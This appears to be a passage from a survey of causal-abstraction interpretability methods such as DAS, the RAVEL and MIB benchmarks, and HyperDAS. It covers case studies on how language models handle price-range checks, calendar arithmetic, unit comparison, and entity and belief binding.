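The tests so far check whether a swap changes what it should. Swapping a subspace for a city's continent should also leave the city's language unchanged, but the loss in ordinary DAS doesn't include this requirement. Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark to measure whether it is met. RAVEL has five entity types, including 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, and several attributes for each type. The attributes for cities are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

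Suppose a method proposes a subspace for the continent. One test uses "Paris is in the continent of" as the base and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source. After the swap, the model should answer "Asia". Another test makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score (for "isolate") is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score, Disentangle, is their average.

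A swap that did nothing would have an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near 0, for an overall score of about 50%. Several methods scored lower than this on Llama2-7B. For entities held out from training, Huang and colleagues report 40.5% for whole vectors, 39.5% for principal components and 48.6% for sparse-autoencoder features. A learned mask over neurons reached 52.2% and DAS 56.5%. They then added the second requirement to the training loss, so that R had to preserve the other attributes as well as change the target. This version, multi-task DAS, scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on familiar entities in new prompts, where ordinary DAS scored 57.3%.

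Even multi-task DAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that trained on labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from any one method. Unsurprisingly, giving the model the information that a city is in Japan also changes its answer about the city's language. Language and continent were separable. Separation also improved with depth, with the Iso score for the country attribute rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

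### The MIB benchmark

RAVEL covers one kind of knowledge. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares search methods across several tasks and models. Half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the parts of a network that matter for a task, and the other half tests whether, given an algorithm, it can find the place in the network that matches one of the algorithm's variables.

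In one task, the model reads that a box is brown and must choose the letter next to "brown" from four options. The hypothesis is that it first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base labels its options A, B, C and D and the fourth is right, while the source labels its options W, X, Y and Z and the second is right. The swap should produce "B", the base's second letter, if the place holds the position, and "X" if it holds the answer itself. The other tasks are school science questions in the same format, two-digit addition, the continent, country and language of cities from RAVEL, and a task about names. Mueller and colleagues discarded all pairs in which the model got either input wrong.

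The table gives some of the IIA scores for Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the score for the best layer. The top row, from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), gives the score for a random subspace of the same size as the one in DAS.

| What the researchers swap | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Carried 1 in addition | Continent | Country |
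|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 62 (62) | 51 (51) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |
| Neurons, by mask | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components, by mask | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Autoencoder features, by mask | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
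| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |

DAS has the highest score in every column, and sparse-autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons here. DAS has an unfair advantage because it builds its directions for the variable in question, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that don't. But the comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fair, because both used the same kind of mask and the same training signal. The autoencoder didn't help for a variable that someone had already defined.

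Some of the scores look much less impressive when compared with the random row. On the continent task, autoencoder features averaged 64, only two points above a random subspace, and whole vectors scored below it. The baseline is high because half the pairs in that task require no change.

For the answer letter, swapping the whole vector worked in 100% of cases at the best layer in both Llama and Gemma-2 2B, so there is no need to train anything at that layer. But averaged over layers, swapping whole vectors did much worse than DAS, because at many layers the same vector also held the position.

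Addition was the main failure. The supposed variable is whether the last digits sum to ten or more, so that a 1 carries over. For Gemma, every method scored close to chance, and DAS (31) scored slightly below the mask over neurons (33). Llama did better, possibly because its tokenizer keeps a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma's splits it into digits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may store it in a way that no set of linear directions captures, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

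MIB's addition scores also differ between versions of the paper. The figures here come from the latest version, and Muratore and Mathis reproduced them. They could not reproduce one of the results for the names task in GPT-2, which is measured as an error, so lower is better. For the identity of a name, MIB reports 2.08 for DAS and 2.82 for whole vectors, but Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they ran DAS.

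### Non-linear extensions

If straight directions are too restrictive, the natural remedy is to allow curved ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the MIB tasks in which one team tried this with two extensions of DAS. The first added a small multi-layer perceptron during training, and the second only passed the features through a simple S-shaped function.

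With Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised the average score for continent from 75 to 84, for country from 58 to 70, and for language from 63 to 72. The more complex one did about as well on those three and raised the score for answer position in the colour questions from 77 to 81. On addition, the one task where a curved representation might have explained the earlier failure, the simpler extension scored 53, against 54 for ordinary DAS, and the team submitted no result for the more complex one.

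Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. Proofs about very flexible maps support this warning. Until someone runs those controls, the gains on RAVEL are hard to interpret.

### Reducing the work done by hand

All these methods need someone to choose the token positions. For facts about an entity, researchers usually choose the last token of its name, which doesn't suit every entity. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer to choose the positions, though the researcher still picks the layer. This transformer takes a description such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's activations on the base and source inputs. It then selects which tokens to pair between the two inputs and adapts a shared subspace to the description.

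On RAVEL with Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7% with a separate HyperDAS for each type of entity and 80.7% with a single one for all five types. Multi-task DAS at fixed tokens scored 76.0%. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation to train as multi-task DAS, but it used less memory when there were many attributes, because one HyperDAS can handle all of them. For RAVEL's 23 attributes, it used 68 gigabytes, compared with about 110 for multi-task DAS.

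A method as powerful as HyperDAS can get excellent scores without isolating anything. If it had access to the attribute the base prompt asked about, it could swap only when that attribute matched the description and do nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues therefore hid that part of the prompt from it. They also penalised solutions that blended many tokens together, and used strict one-to-one pairs in the final test.

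For cities with three-token names, HyperDAS nearly always took the information from the last token of the source's name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base's. This is odd because if a variable has a single location, reading and writing should both use it. When the researchers encouraged HyperDAS to choose the same position in the source and the base, the average score fell to 76.9%, almost level with multi-task DAS. Most of the drop came from verbs. The score for cities rose slightly, so the improvement on cities doesn't depend on using different positions.

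### Taking the expected answers from the model

Researchers using DAS must also write an algorithm before studying the network. Muratore and Mathis point out that DAS training uses only the answer the algorithm predicts for each swap, not its internal steps. In their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions, the researcher instead supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and everything else comes from the frozen model.

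In one example, the base is a question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A and "brown" second. The list is those four labels in order. If the model gives a probability of 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each of the others, its reading, after rescaling to add up to 1, is 0.06, 0.82, 0.06 and 0.06. The source is another question with its own labels, for which the model gives the fourth option the highest probability. After the swap, the base should have the source's reading, so the most probable label should be its own fourth one, A. Training searches for a subspace that produces this result, much as in DAS, but with the source's full set of probabilities as the target. Training doesn't require the correct answers, and the base and source can be paired at random.

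In a test on answer position in Gemma-2 2B, with equal training for both methods, the new method scored 90.2% and DAS scored 91.7%. The difference is small given that the new method does not require matched pairs. On RAVEL, the new method trailed DAS for all three attributes in both models. The model's probabilities there were often spread over many answers, which made them a poor target. How much work the new method saves also depends on the variable. For the carried 1 in 47 + 28, the list of answers has to contain 75 and 65, and writing it requires doing the sum.

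The method's clearest advantage is on questions that the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained the subspace on 2,241 science questions, of which Gemma answered 79.7% correctly, and tested swaps between new questions. In 111 of the test pairs, Gemma's own answer to the source question was wrong. Swapping the subspace carried that wrong answer over to the base question in 85.9% of these pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers instead of Gemma's own. The model's own answers are therefore the better training target for explaining its mistakes, because the explanation depends on the variable as the model represents it.

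They also took subspaces trained on questions with capital letters as labels and applied them, unchanged, to questions with other labels. When both questions had lowercase letters, every swap worked. When only the source question had digits, 92% to 96% worked. But when the base question had digits, only 45% to 49% worked, even though Gemma answered 95% of such questions correctly. DAS gave similar results. The subspace evidently stores the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but when the options are numbered, Gemma also uses information stored elsewhere.

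## Explaining numerical decisions

Arithmetic is a good test for causal abstraction because there are usually several ways to reach the same answer, each with its own intermediate results. Language models also make many numerical mistakes, and these are harder to explain because an algorithm that is always right can't account for a wrong answer.

### Is the price in range?

When Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca in 2023, they knew of no earlier work that had applied causal abstraction to a large general-purpose language model. They needed a task that involved an intermediate step and that the model could do, but models of the time mostly failed the maths, logic and coding questions they tried. In the task they chose, the prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, such as 3.00 and 8.00 dollars, and then gives a price. The researchers kept the width of the range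 between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ranges. Even with this restriction, it answered only 85% of the questions correctly.

They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly.

| Algorithm | What the swapped variable holds | Best IIA | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
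| Both boundaries | That check, plus a second variable for the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits themselves | 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |

The mid-point algorithm measures how far the price is from the middle of the range and outputs yes if that distance is at most half the range's width.

Suppose the range is 3.00 to 8.00 in both inputs, the base price is 5.00 and the source price is 1.00. The correct answer for the base is yes. The source price is below 3.00, so it fails the left-boundary check, and swapping the result of that check into the base should change the answer to no. Both inputs have the same limits and the same mid-point, 5.50, so swapping the mid-point or the bracket should leave the answer at yes.

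If the answer changes to no, the place holds more than the mid-point or the limits. But the change is not yet good evidence that it holds the left-boundary check, because the source's own answer is no, so a place that held the final answer or just the price would produce the same result. Another example from Wu and colleagues happens to rule out these possibilities too. The base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, while the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer to both is no. But the source's price is above its lower limit and the base's price is below its upper limit, so swapping the left-boundary check should produce yes. Swapping the final answer, the price, the mid-point or the limits would leave the answer at no.

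Across many such pairs, the left-boundary check scored about 40 points more than a random subspace, while the mid-point scored only about 10 points more. The two successful algorithms are compatible, since the left-boundary algorithm is a simplified version of the one with both checks and leaves the upper limit to the final step. The algorithm with both checks scored slightly lower, probably because finding places for two variables at once is harder. The left-boundary score is also higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which can happen when a swap leaves the model better able to answer.

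The checks were clearest around layer 10, a token or two after the price. Scores dropped over the next few tokens and rose again at the final token. Alpaca therefore seems to complete the checks soon after processing the price and later copy the results to the position where it answers.

The low scores for the mid-point and the bracket suggest that Alpaca doesn't carry the limits forward as a unit. It still has to represent the limits somewhere in order to answer, but they come before the price in the prompt, and the search covered only the tokens from the price onwards. Attention can retrieve the limits from those earlier tokens.

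### Testing the price checks in new settings

The subspace that encodes whether the price is above the lower limit shouldn't change with the limit, the start of the prompt, or the words Alpaca uses to answer. To test this, the researchers learned a subspace in one setting and used it unchanged in another.

For the left-boundary check, they trained on questions with a range of 5.49 to 8.49, where the IIA was 0.94, and it was 0.95 on questions with a range of 2.51 to 5.51. For both boundaries, the IIA was 0.83 when they added irrelevant sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" to the start of the prompt, compared with 0.86 in the main experiment. It was also 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer True or False instead of yes or no. A subspace that merely pushed Alpaca towards the word "yes" would probably have failed that last test. The swaps worked less well in the last few layers at the final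 token, where Alpaca has presumably begun to turn the checks into answer words.

Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm with both boundaries on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong. The IIA was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on questions that Alpaca got right. It was highest at much the same layers and tokens as in the main results (the correlation was 0.84). They concluded that Alpaca probably uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer.

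That is plausible, since 0.71 is well above what a random subspace achieves. But it doesn't explain why Alpaca answered yes for a particular out-of-range price. All four algorithms give the right answer to every question, so none of them has a step that could go wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work model the errors in more detail.

### Six months after August

To find the month six months after August, a person might count forward past December to February. A network could do something similar with rotations. Language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, and small transformers trained on clock-like arithmetic compute with periodic functions. One might therefore expect Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, to start at August and move halfway around the circle.

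*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama instead finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8, since August is month 8, much as it would for an ordinary sum. It then converts the result, 14, to February. It does the same for questions about hours and, with some complications, weekdays.

Llama's mistakes already suggest this. It answers every month question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but its accuracy falls to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and to 31% for sums from 25 to 36. If Llama simply rotated around a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" should be equally easy. Still, accuracy alone is weak evidence, because questions with large sums might be rarer in the training data.

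### What happens at layer 18

To find where Llama does the calculation, the researchers ran DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. For each task they looked for three variables at the final token of the prompt: the starting value, the offset and the answer. For example, if the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", replacing the base's starting month with the source's should produce December, two months after October.

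The table gives the best IIA (%) at layer 18 on pairs held out from training. The starting value and offset columns are for the residual stream just before the layer's MLP, and the answer column is for the stream just after it.

| Task | Starting value | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

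The score for the starting month drops by about 80 points after the MLP at layer 18. This MLP therefore appears to take the month and the offset as input and output something that determines the answer. Plain addition fits less well, because the two numbers were already hard to swap separately before the MLP.

These scores show where the calculation happens but not how it works. It could be a rotation around the calendar, which would also combine a month and an offset into an answer, so the researchers trained probes to look for the circle. They found it at the token for the starting month, but at the final token they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the calculation at layer 18.

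There is another reason not to read too much into the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama's activations around the weekday circle at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as if the days were seven separate states rather than points on a continuous circle.

### Swapping between sums and calendar questions

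Feucht and colleagues distinguished addition from rotation by swapping activations between different tasks. They used "six months after August" as the source and an unrelated sum as the base, and swapped only the subspaces that DAS had found for the answers. If Llama has computed 14 by layer 18, the swap should make it answer the sum with 14, whereas there would be no reason to expect 14 if it had computed February directly.

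Llama output the expected number in over 60% of these swaps, and it never output a month. Questions with the same final answer also produced different numbers. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but the first led Llama to output 9 and the second 21. So at this point Llama still has information that the name of the month doesn't contain.

The 60% includes cases where Llama answered 100 more than the expected sum, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that calendar questions never require Llama to represent hundreds, so the swap leaves the hundreds unspecified.

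They also ran the experiment in the other direction, inserting activations from addition prompts into calendar questions. Activations from "6+8=", for example, should make Llama answer any month question with February. At layer 18, these swaps worked at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly on its own.

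### Where the wrong months come from

Researchers can also use these swaps to locate a mistake. For example, Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong. The sum is 10 + 20 = 30, and the right answer is June. When the researchers swapped activations from failed month questions into addition prompts, Llama gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. This is close to the rate for month questions in general, so Llama seems to compute the sum about as reliably on the questions it fails as on the others.

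The swaps from addition to months support the same conclusion. Llama is right about 97% of the time on plain addition, so the inserted sums are nearly always correct. But the answers got worse as the sums grew, and the mistakes closely resembled those on ordinary month questions. A correct sum doesn't help much if Llama then fails to convert it to a month. Llama also does poorly on explicit questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod 12?", which ask for the remainder after dividing the sum by 12.

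So Llama probably got the October question wrong because it reached 30 but failed to convert it to June. This explanation is much more specific than any the price study could offer for a single mistake, but it is incomplete. In the other 37% of interventions, either the sum was wrong or the swap didn't transfer it properly, and we can't tell which from the 63% figure. Feucht and colleagues also didn't study how Llama converts a sum into a month, where most of the errors seem to arise.

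### Adding on several clocks at once

The researchers went on to study how Llama represents the sum. It uses what they call Fourier features, which work like the hands of several clocks running at different speeds. On a clock with period T, the number n sits at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

On a clock with period 10, the number 14 is four tenths of the way round, as are 4 and 24, so this clock gives only the last digit. On a clock with period 20, 4 and 14 are on opposite sides. A clock with period 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) notes that the number embeddings of pretrained language models generally break down into components like these.

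Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition for every period up to 150 and got clear signals at 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a decimal number system. When they applied the same probes to month questions, they again saw circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, even though the natural period for months is 12.

To check that Llama uses these features, the researchers changed them directly. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving every clock hand to the position for 6 should produce June. This worked on average across all the tasks, although the probes were not trained on any calendar questions. But the researchers had to make the features ten times their normal strength, and the results varied a lot between prompts. The intervention worked well on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". The clocks clearly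 influence the answer, but Llama probably uses other information too.

This way of adding may also help explain why no method in the MIB benchmark found a convincing variable in the same Llama model for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Each clock can add by itself, wrapping around when it passes the top, so a network can add this way without a separate variable for the carry.

### The 28 neurons

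Each unit in an MLP, also called a neuron, adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. To find the neurons that compute the sum, Feucht and colleagues looked for those at layer 18 whose directions lie largely within the subspace that DAS had found for the answer to an addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. All but one of the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

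The next table shows Llama's percentage accuracy when the researchers set the 28 neurons to zero and when they instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero. The calendar questions have offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
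| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

Keeping only these 28 neurons in that MLP preserves most of Llama's accuracy, so they account for most of the MLP's contribution to the task. But Llama remains well above chance without them, so other parts of the network can partly compensate. The list is probably incomplete. The researchers chose the threshold by eye, and when they kept only the 28, most of the new addition errors involved large numbers, so they suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

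The neurons fall into groups, one for each clock. Each neuron multiplies two readings from the residual stream, and in many neurons one reading responds mostly to the starting value and the other to the offset. In one neuron with period 5, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both are high for "six hours after 15:00". For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions of the neurons in each group add up to an arrow that points roughly to 22 on that group's clock, though no single neuron computes the sum.

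The smallest group has two neurons, which track whether the sum is odd or even. Setting both to zero in month questions moved probability from the correct month to the months on either side of it.

### Loose ends in the calendar study

Weekdays fit the account less well than months and hours. When the researchers swapped activations from weekday questions into addition prompts, the resulting numbers were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. The experiment with the clock features worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, and they say they have no good explanation for this. The 28 neurons clearly matter for weekday questions, but the numbering Llama uses is uncertain. The weekday swaps are also less convincing than the month swaps, because the weekday numbering was chosen afterward to fit the results, while January was 1 from the start.

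The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It doesn't show how Llama answers "What month is four months before July?"

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used these findings to improve the model. Llama initially got 36.3% of month questions with sums of up to 96 right. They then trained a small set of added weights on questions with sums of up to 24. The training moved the clock features for the starting month and the offset at layer 18 closer to their ideal positions, rather than rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training on the correct answers.

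A further experiment suggests that blurry clock features were not the main cause of the mistakes. When Todd and colleagues inserted the sharpened features from the trained model into the original one, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Swapping the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on the clock features must therefore have changed something else that matters more. This is consistent with the evidence that the original model often has the right sum and goes wrong afterwards.

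### Is 110 cm more than 1.2 m?

Comparing quantities with different units is another task where two sensible algorithms always agree. One converts both quantities to the same unit and compares the results. The other compares the ratio of the numbers with the ratio of the units. For example, 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm because 110 is about 92 times as large as 1.2, but a metre is 100 times as long as a centimetre.

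Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, express this with logarithms. If the numbers are r₁ and r₂, and the sizes of their units are s₁ and s₂, the first quantity is larger whenever the following sum, which they call the Quantity Margin, is positive:

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

In the example, the first bracket is 1.96 and the second is −2, so the margin is −0.04. Grouping the terms as (log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂) gives the algorithm that converts units first. Both groupings have the same total, so the two algorithms always give the same answer.

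The researchers studied models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All of them did worse when the quantities were close. In a test with metric lengths, Qwen3-4B-Base, the main example, made no errors when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other. When the larger was less than about 1.6 times the smaller, its accuracy was between 75% and 79%.

### Comparing the rival variables

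Sasaki and colleagues used DAS to test four sets of variables. They swapped all the variables in a set at once, taking each variable's value from its own source input, so a swap could combine the number comparison from one question with the unit comparison from another.

Suppose the base is "3 m or 2 m", the source for the first variable is "2 m or 50 cm", and the source for the second is "5 m or 1 m". The first quantity is larger in all three questions. If the variables are the number comparison and the unit comparison, their values after the swap are that the second number is 25 times the first and that the units are the same, so the model should choose the second quantity. If the variables are the two converted lengths, their values after the swap are 2 m and 1 m, so the model should still choose the first. A change in the answer is therefore evidence that the model compares numbers and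 units separately rather than converting the lengths.

The strongest effects were at the last token of the second unit, where the model has read everything it needs. The table gives the IIA at that token for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, averaged over layers 18, 20 and 22. Guessing would give an IIA of 0.50. The researchers matched the test examples across the four sets so no set had easier ones.

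| Variables | IIA |
|---|---|
| Difference between the numbers, difference between the units | 0.891 |
| Each quantity on a common scale | 0.808 |
| Difference between the numbers, each unit separately | 0.805 |
| Each number and each unit separately | 0.777 |

The set with the two differences also scored better in the other models and with other units, including imperial lengths and mixtures of grams and pounds. Its advantage didn't depend on the size of the subspaces. As a check, the researchers swapped the source inputs for the two learned subspaces, and the score fell to about chance.

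The margin over the alternatives is only about eight points, though, and the alternatives also score far above chance. This may be partly because the different sets predict the same answer for many swaps. The result is evidence about which description fits best, but it doesn't rule out that the models also convert units to some extent.

### Does the model use rules of thumb?

Sasaki and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the models rely on heuristics, meaning cues that are often but not always right. The DAS result can't establish this by itself, because adding the exact difference between the numbers to the exact difference between the units is a correct algorithm.

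The evidence for heuristics comes from a separate analysis. For each question, the researchers used the probabilities Qwen3-4B-Base gave to the two answers to measure how strongly it preferred one quantity to the other. They then fitted linear models to predict this preference from different sets of cues, and measured how much of its variation each set explained on new questions.

The exact Quantity Margin explained 69% of the variation across all questions but only 2% on close ones, where the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller. Two much cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% across all questions and 76% on close ones. Converting both quantities to a common scale did little better than the Quantity Margin.

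These crude cues would lead to predictable mistakes. In both "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", the larger number is on the left and the larger unit is on the right. A model that used only these cues would therefore choose the same side both times and get one question wrong.

The case for heuristics is strongest on close questions. The relationship between the margin and the model's preference may not be linear, so the researchers also tried an S-shaped curve. With that curve, the exact margin became the best predictor over all questions, but it still did badly on close ones. They accept that a model might use both an exact calculation and heuristics, and that their methods don't rule out an exact calculation.

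The findings also apply only to models that answer immediately. In the examples the researchers looked at, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that writes out its reasoning first, often converted the units explicitly. Asked about 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose the second.

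## Explaining how models track who has what and who believes what

To answer many questions, a language model mainly has to track which things in a text belong together. Researchers call this entity binding. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the model should answer Ann. The pairing of Ann with pie exists only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it in training and has to represent it in its activations.

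The model could do this in more than one way. It could work out that the question concerns the second clause and return the name there, or it could search for the name that goes with the word "pie". Both algorithms are always right, but imperfect versions of them would make different mistakes. For example, we should expect a model that relies on order to confuse neighbouring entries in a long list.

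### Early evidence for retrieval by position

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model attaches the same label, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's.

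To test this, they measured the average difference between the activations for the second country and those for the first, and used it to swap the two countries' labels. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if it now gave each person the other's city. When they also swapped the people's labels, so that the labels matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

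These labels seem to reflect order, but they don't record a word's exact position in the text. When the researchers changed the model's position codes so that Alice and Bob effectively traded places, the answers hardly changed. Evidence for order comes from *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, in which Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used lists of seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In Llama2-7B's layer 8 activations, they found a direction that tracks how early or late a box comes in the list. They call a box's place in the order its ordering ID.

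Dai and colleagues then pushed the activations for Box Z along this direction by one to six steps and asked what the box contained. The answer changed from "coffee" to "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", respectively. Three steps should have produced "coat", the fourth object in the list, but produced "map" again. The direction clearly influences which object the model retrieves, but not perfectly.

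*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) also used seven boxes and reached a similar conclusion. It identified 72 attention heads (separate units in the attention layers) that alone could reproduce all of Llama-7B's accuracy on the task. Some of these heads pass along the position of the right object, and others use that position to fetch the object. But in follow-up tests with various changes to the source text, position swaps produced the predicted object only 16% to 38% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Llama-7B answered only 66% of the original questions correctly, which limits how well any swap could do. Even so, a purely positional algorithm doesn't explain most of these outputs.

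### Stories about what characters know

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* applies the idea of ordering IDs to the harder task of working out what a character in a story believes. The researchers built a dataset called CausalToM (ToM stands for "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others think). Each story has two characters, two objects and two states. In the main example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee.

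The containers are opaque, and the prompt includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw. If the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the answer is "beer"; if the question is what he believes the cup contains, the answer is "unknown". Characters in these stories may lack information but are never mistaken, which makes the task easier than classic tests in which someone has an outdated belief because they missed an event. It also means the basic task is largely entity binding, in which the model must find the drink that goes with both the character and the container.

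The researchers filled in the stories from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. They tried 15 models and chose the three that scored above 80% both on these stories and on a version in which characters can watch each other. These were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The main results are for Llama-3-70B, which scored 95% on the original stories and 92% on the other version.

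Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, drawn from those the model answered correctly. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be a few per cent even when the score is perfect.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

A model that reads from left to right processes the story before the question, so it can't prepare the particular answer in advance. But it can store information in a form that is easy to retrieve later. The study calls Llama's method of doing this a lookback.

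A lookback works like a cloakroom, where one half of a numbered ticket stays with the coat and the other half goes to its owner. In the model, attention copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token where the payload will be used. Attention compares the pointer with the information at each earlier token, finds the matching address, and copies the payload to the later token.

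The proposed algorithm uses two lookbacks. It starts by giving each character, object and drink an ordering ID that records whether it was the first or second of its kind. The pointers are at the final token of the prompt, and the addresses and payloads are at the drink tokens.

| | Pointer | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | Order of the character and the object in the question | Order of the character and the object that go with this drink | Order of the drink |
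| Answer lookback | Order of the drink | Order of the drink | The drink itself |

Suppose the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object, so the binding lookback returns "second drink". The answer lookback then turns this into "coffee". If the question is about the bottle instead, the second character and first object match neither drink, which fits the correct answer, "unknown".

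### How a swap turns coffee into beer

The idea that the model goes through the order of the drinks leads to a distinctive prediction. The base is the story above with the question about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is coffee. In the source, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with a different drink. The question is the same, so the answer is tea. The researchers swapped the residual stream at the final token, the colon after "Answer". The result should depend on what that token holds.

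| What the final token holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | coffee |
| The words "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| The drink itself | tea |
| The drink's place in the order | beer |

The source's pointer refers to the first drink, and the first drink in the base is beer. Neither input would produce this answer by itself. A swap that only damaged the computation might also produce "beer" sometimes, because it is the only other drink in the base story, but probably not consistently.

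Swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", so at those layers the final token holds the pointer. After layer 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the token holds the drink itself. The answer lookback must happen in between. Swapping only a subspace, found by training a mask over the main directions of variation, gave the same results.

They located the earlier steps in a similar way. To test the drink tokens, they used a source with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vector for "beer" in the base with the vector for "beer" in the source, where it came second, and did the same for "coffee". If these vectors held only the words, the swap would have had no effect, because the words were the same. But the answer changed to the other drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38, so the vectors also hold the address and the order of the drink.

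Perhaps the most convincing experiment swaps the ordering IDs at the characters and objects, where they originate. If the model copies these IDs into both the pointer and the address, the swap alone should have no effect, because both copies change and still match. But if the researchers also hold the drink tokens fixed, only the pointer changes, and the answer should become the other drink. This is what happened at layers 20 to 34. Without something like a pointer and an address, it would be hard to explain why holding part of the network fixed makes the swap more effective.

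### When one character can watch another

In the other version of the task, the story ends by stating who can see whom. For example, Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, so Bob should also have a belief about Carla's cup. The study proposes a third lookback, in which the model creates a "visibility ID" at that final sentence. Later tokens use a copy of this ID as a pointer to retrieve information about the character being watched.

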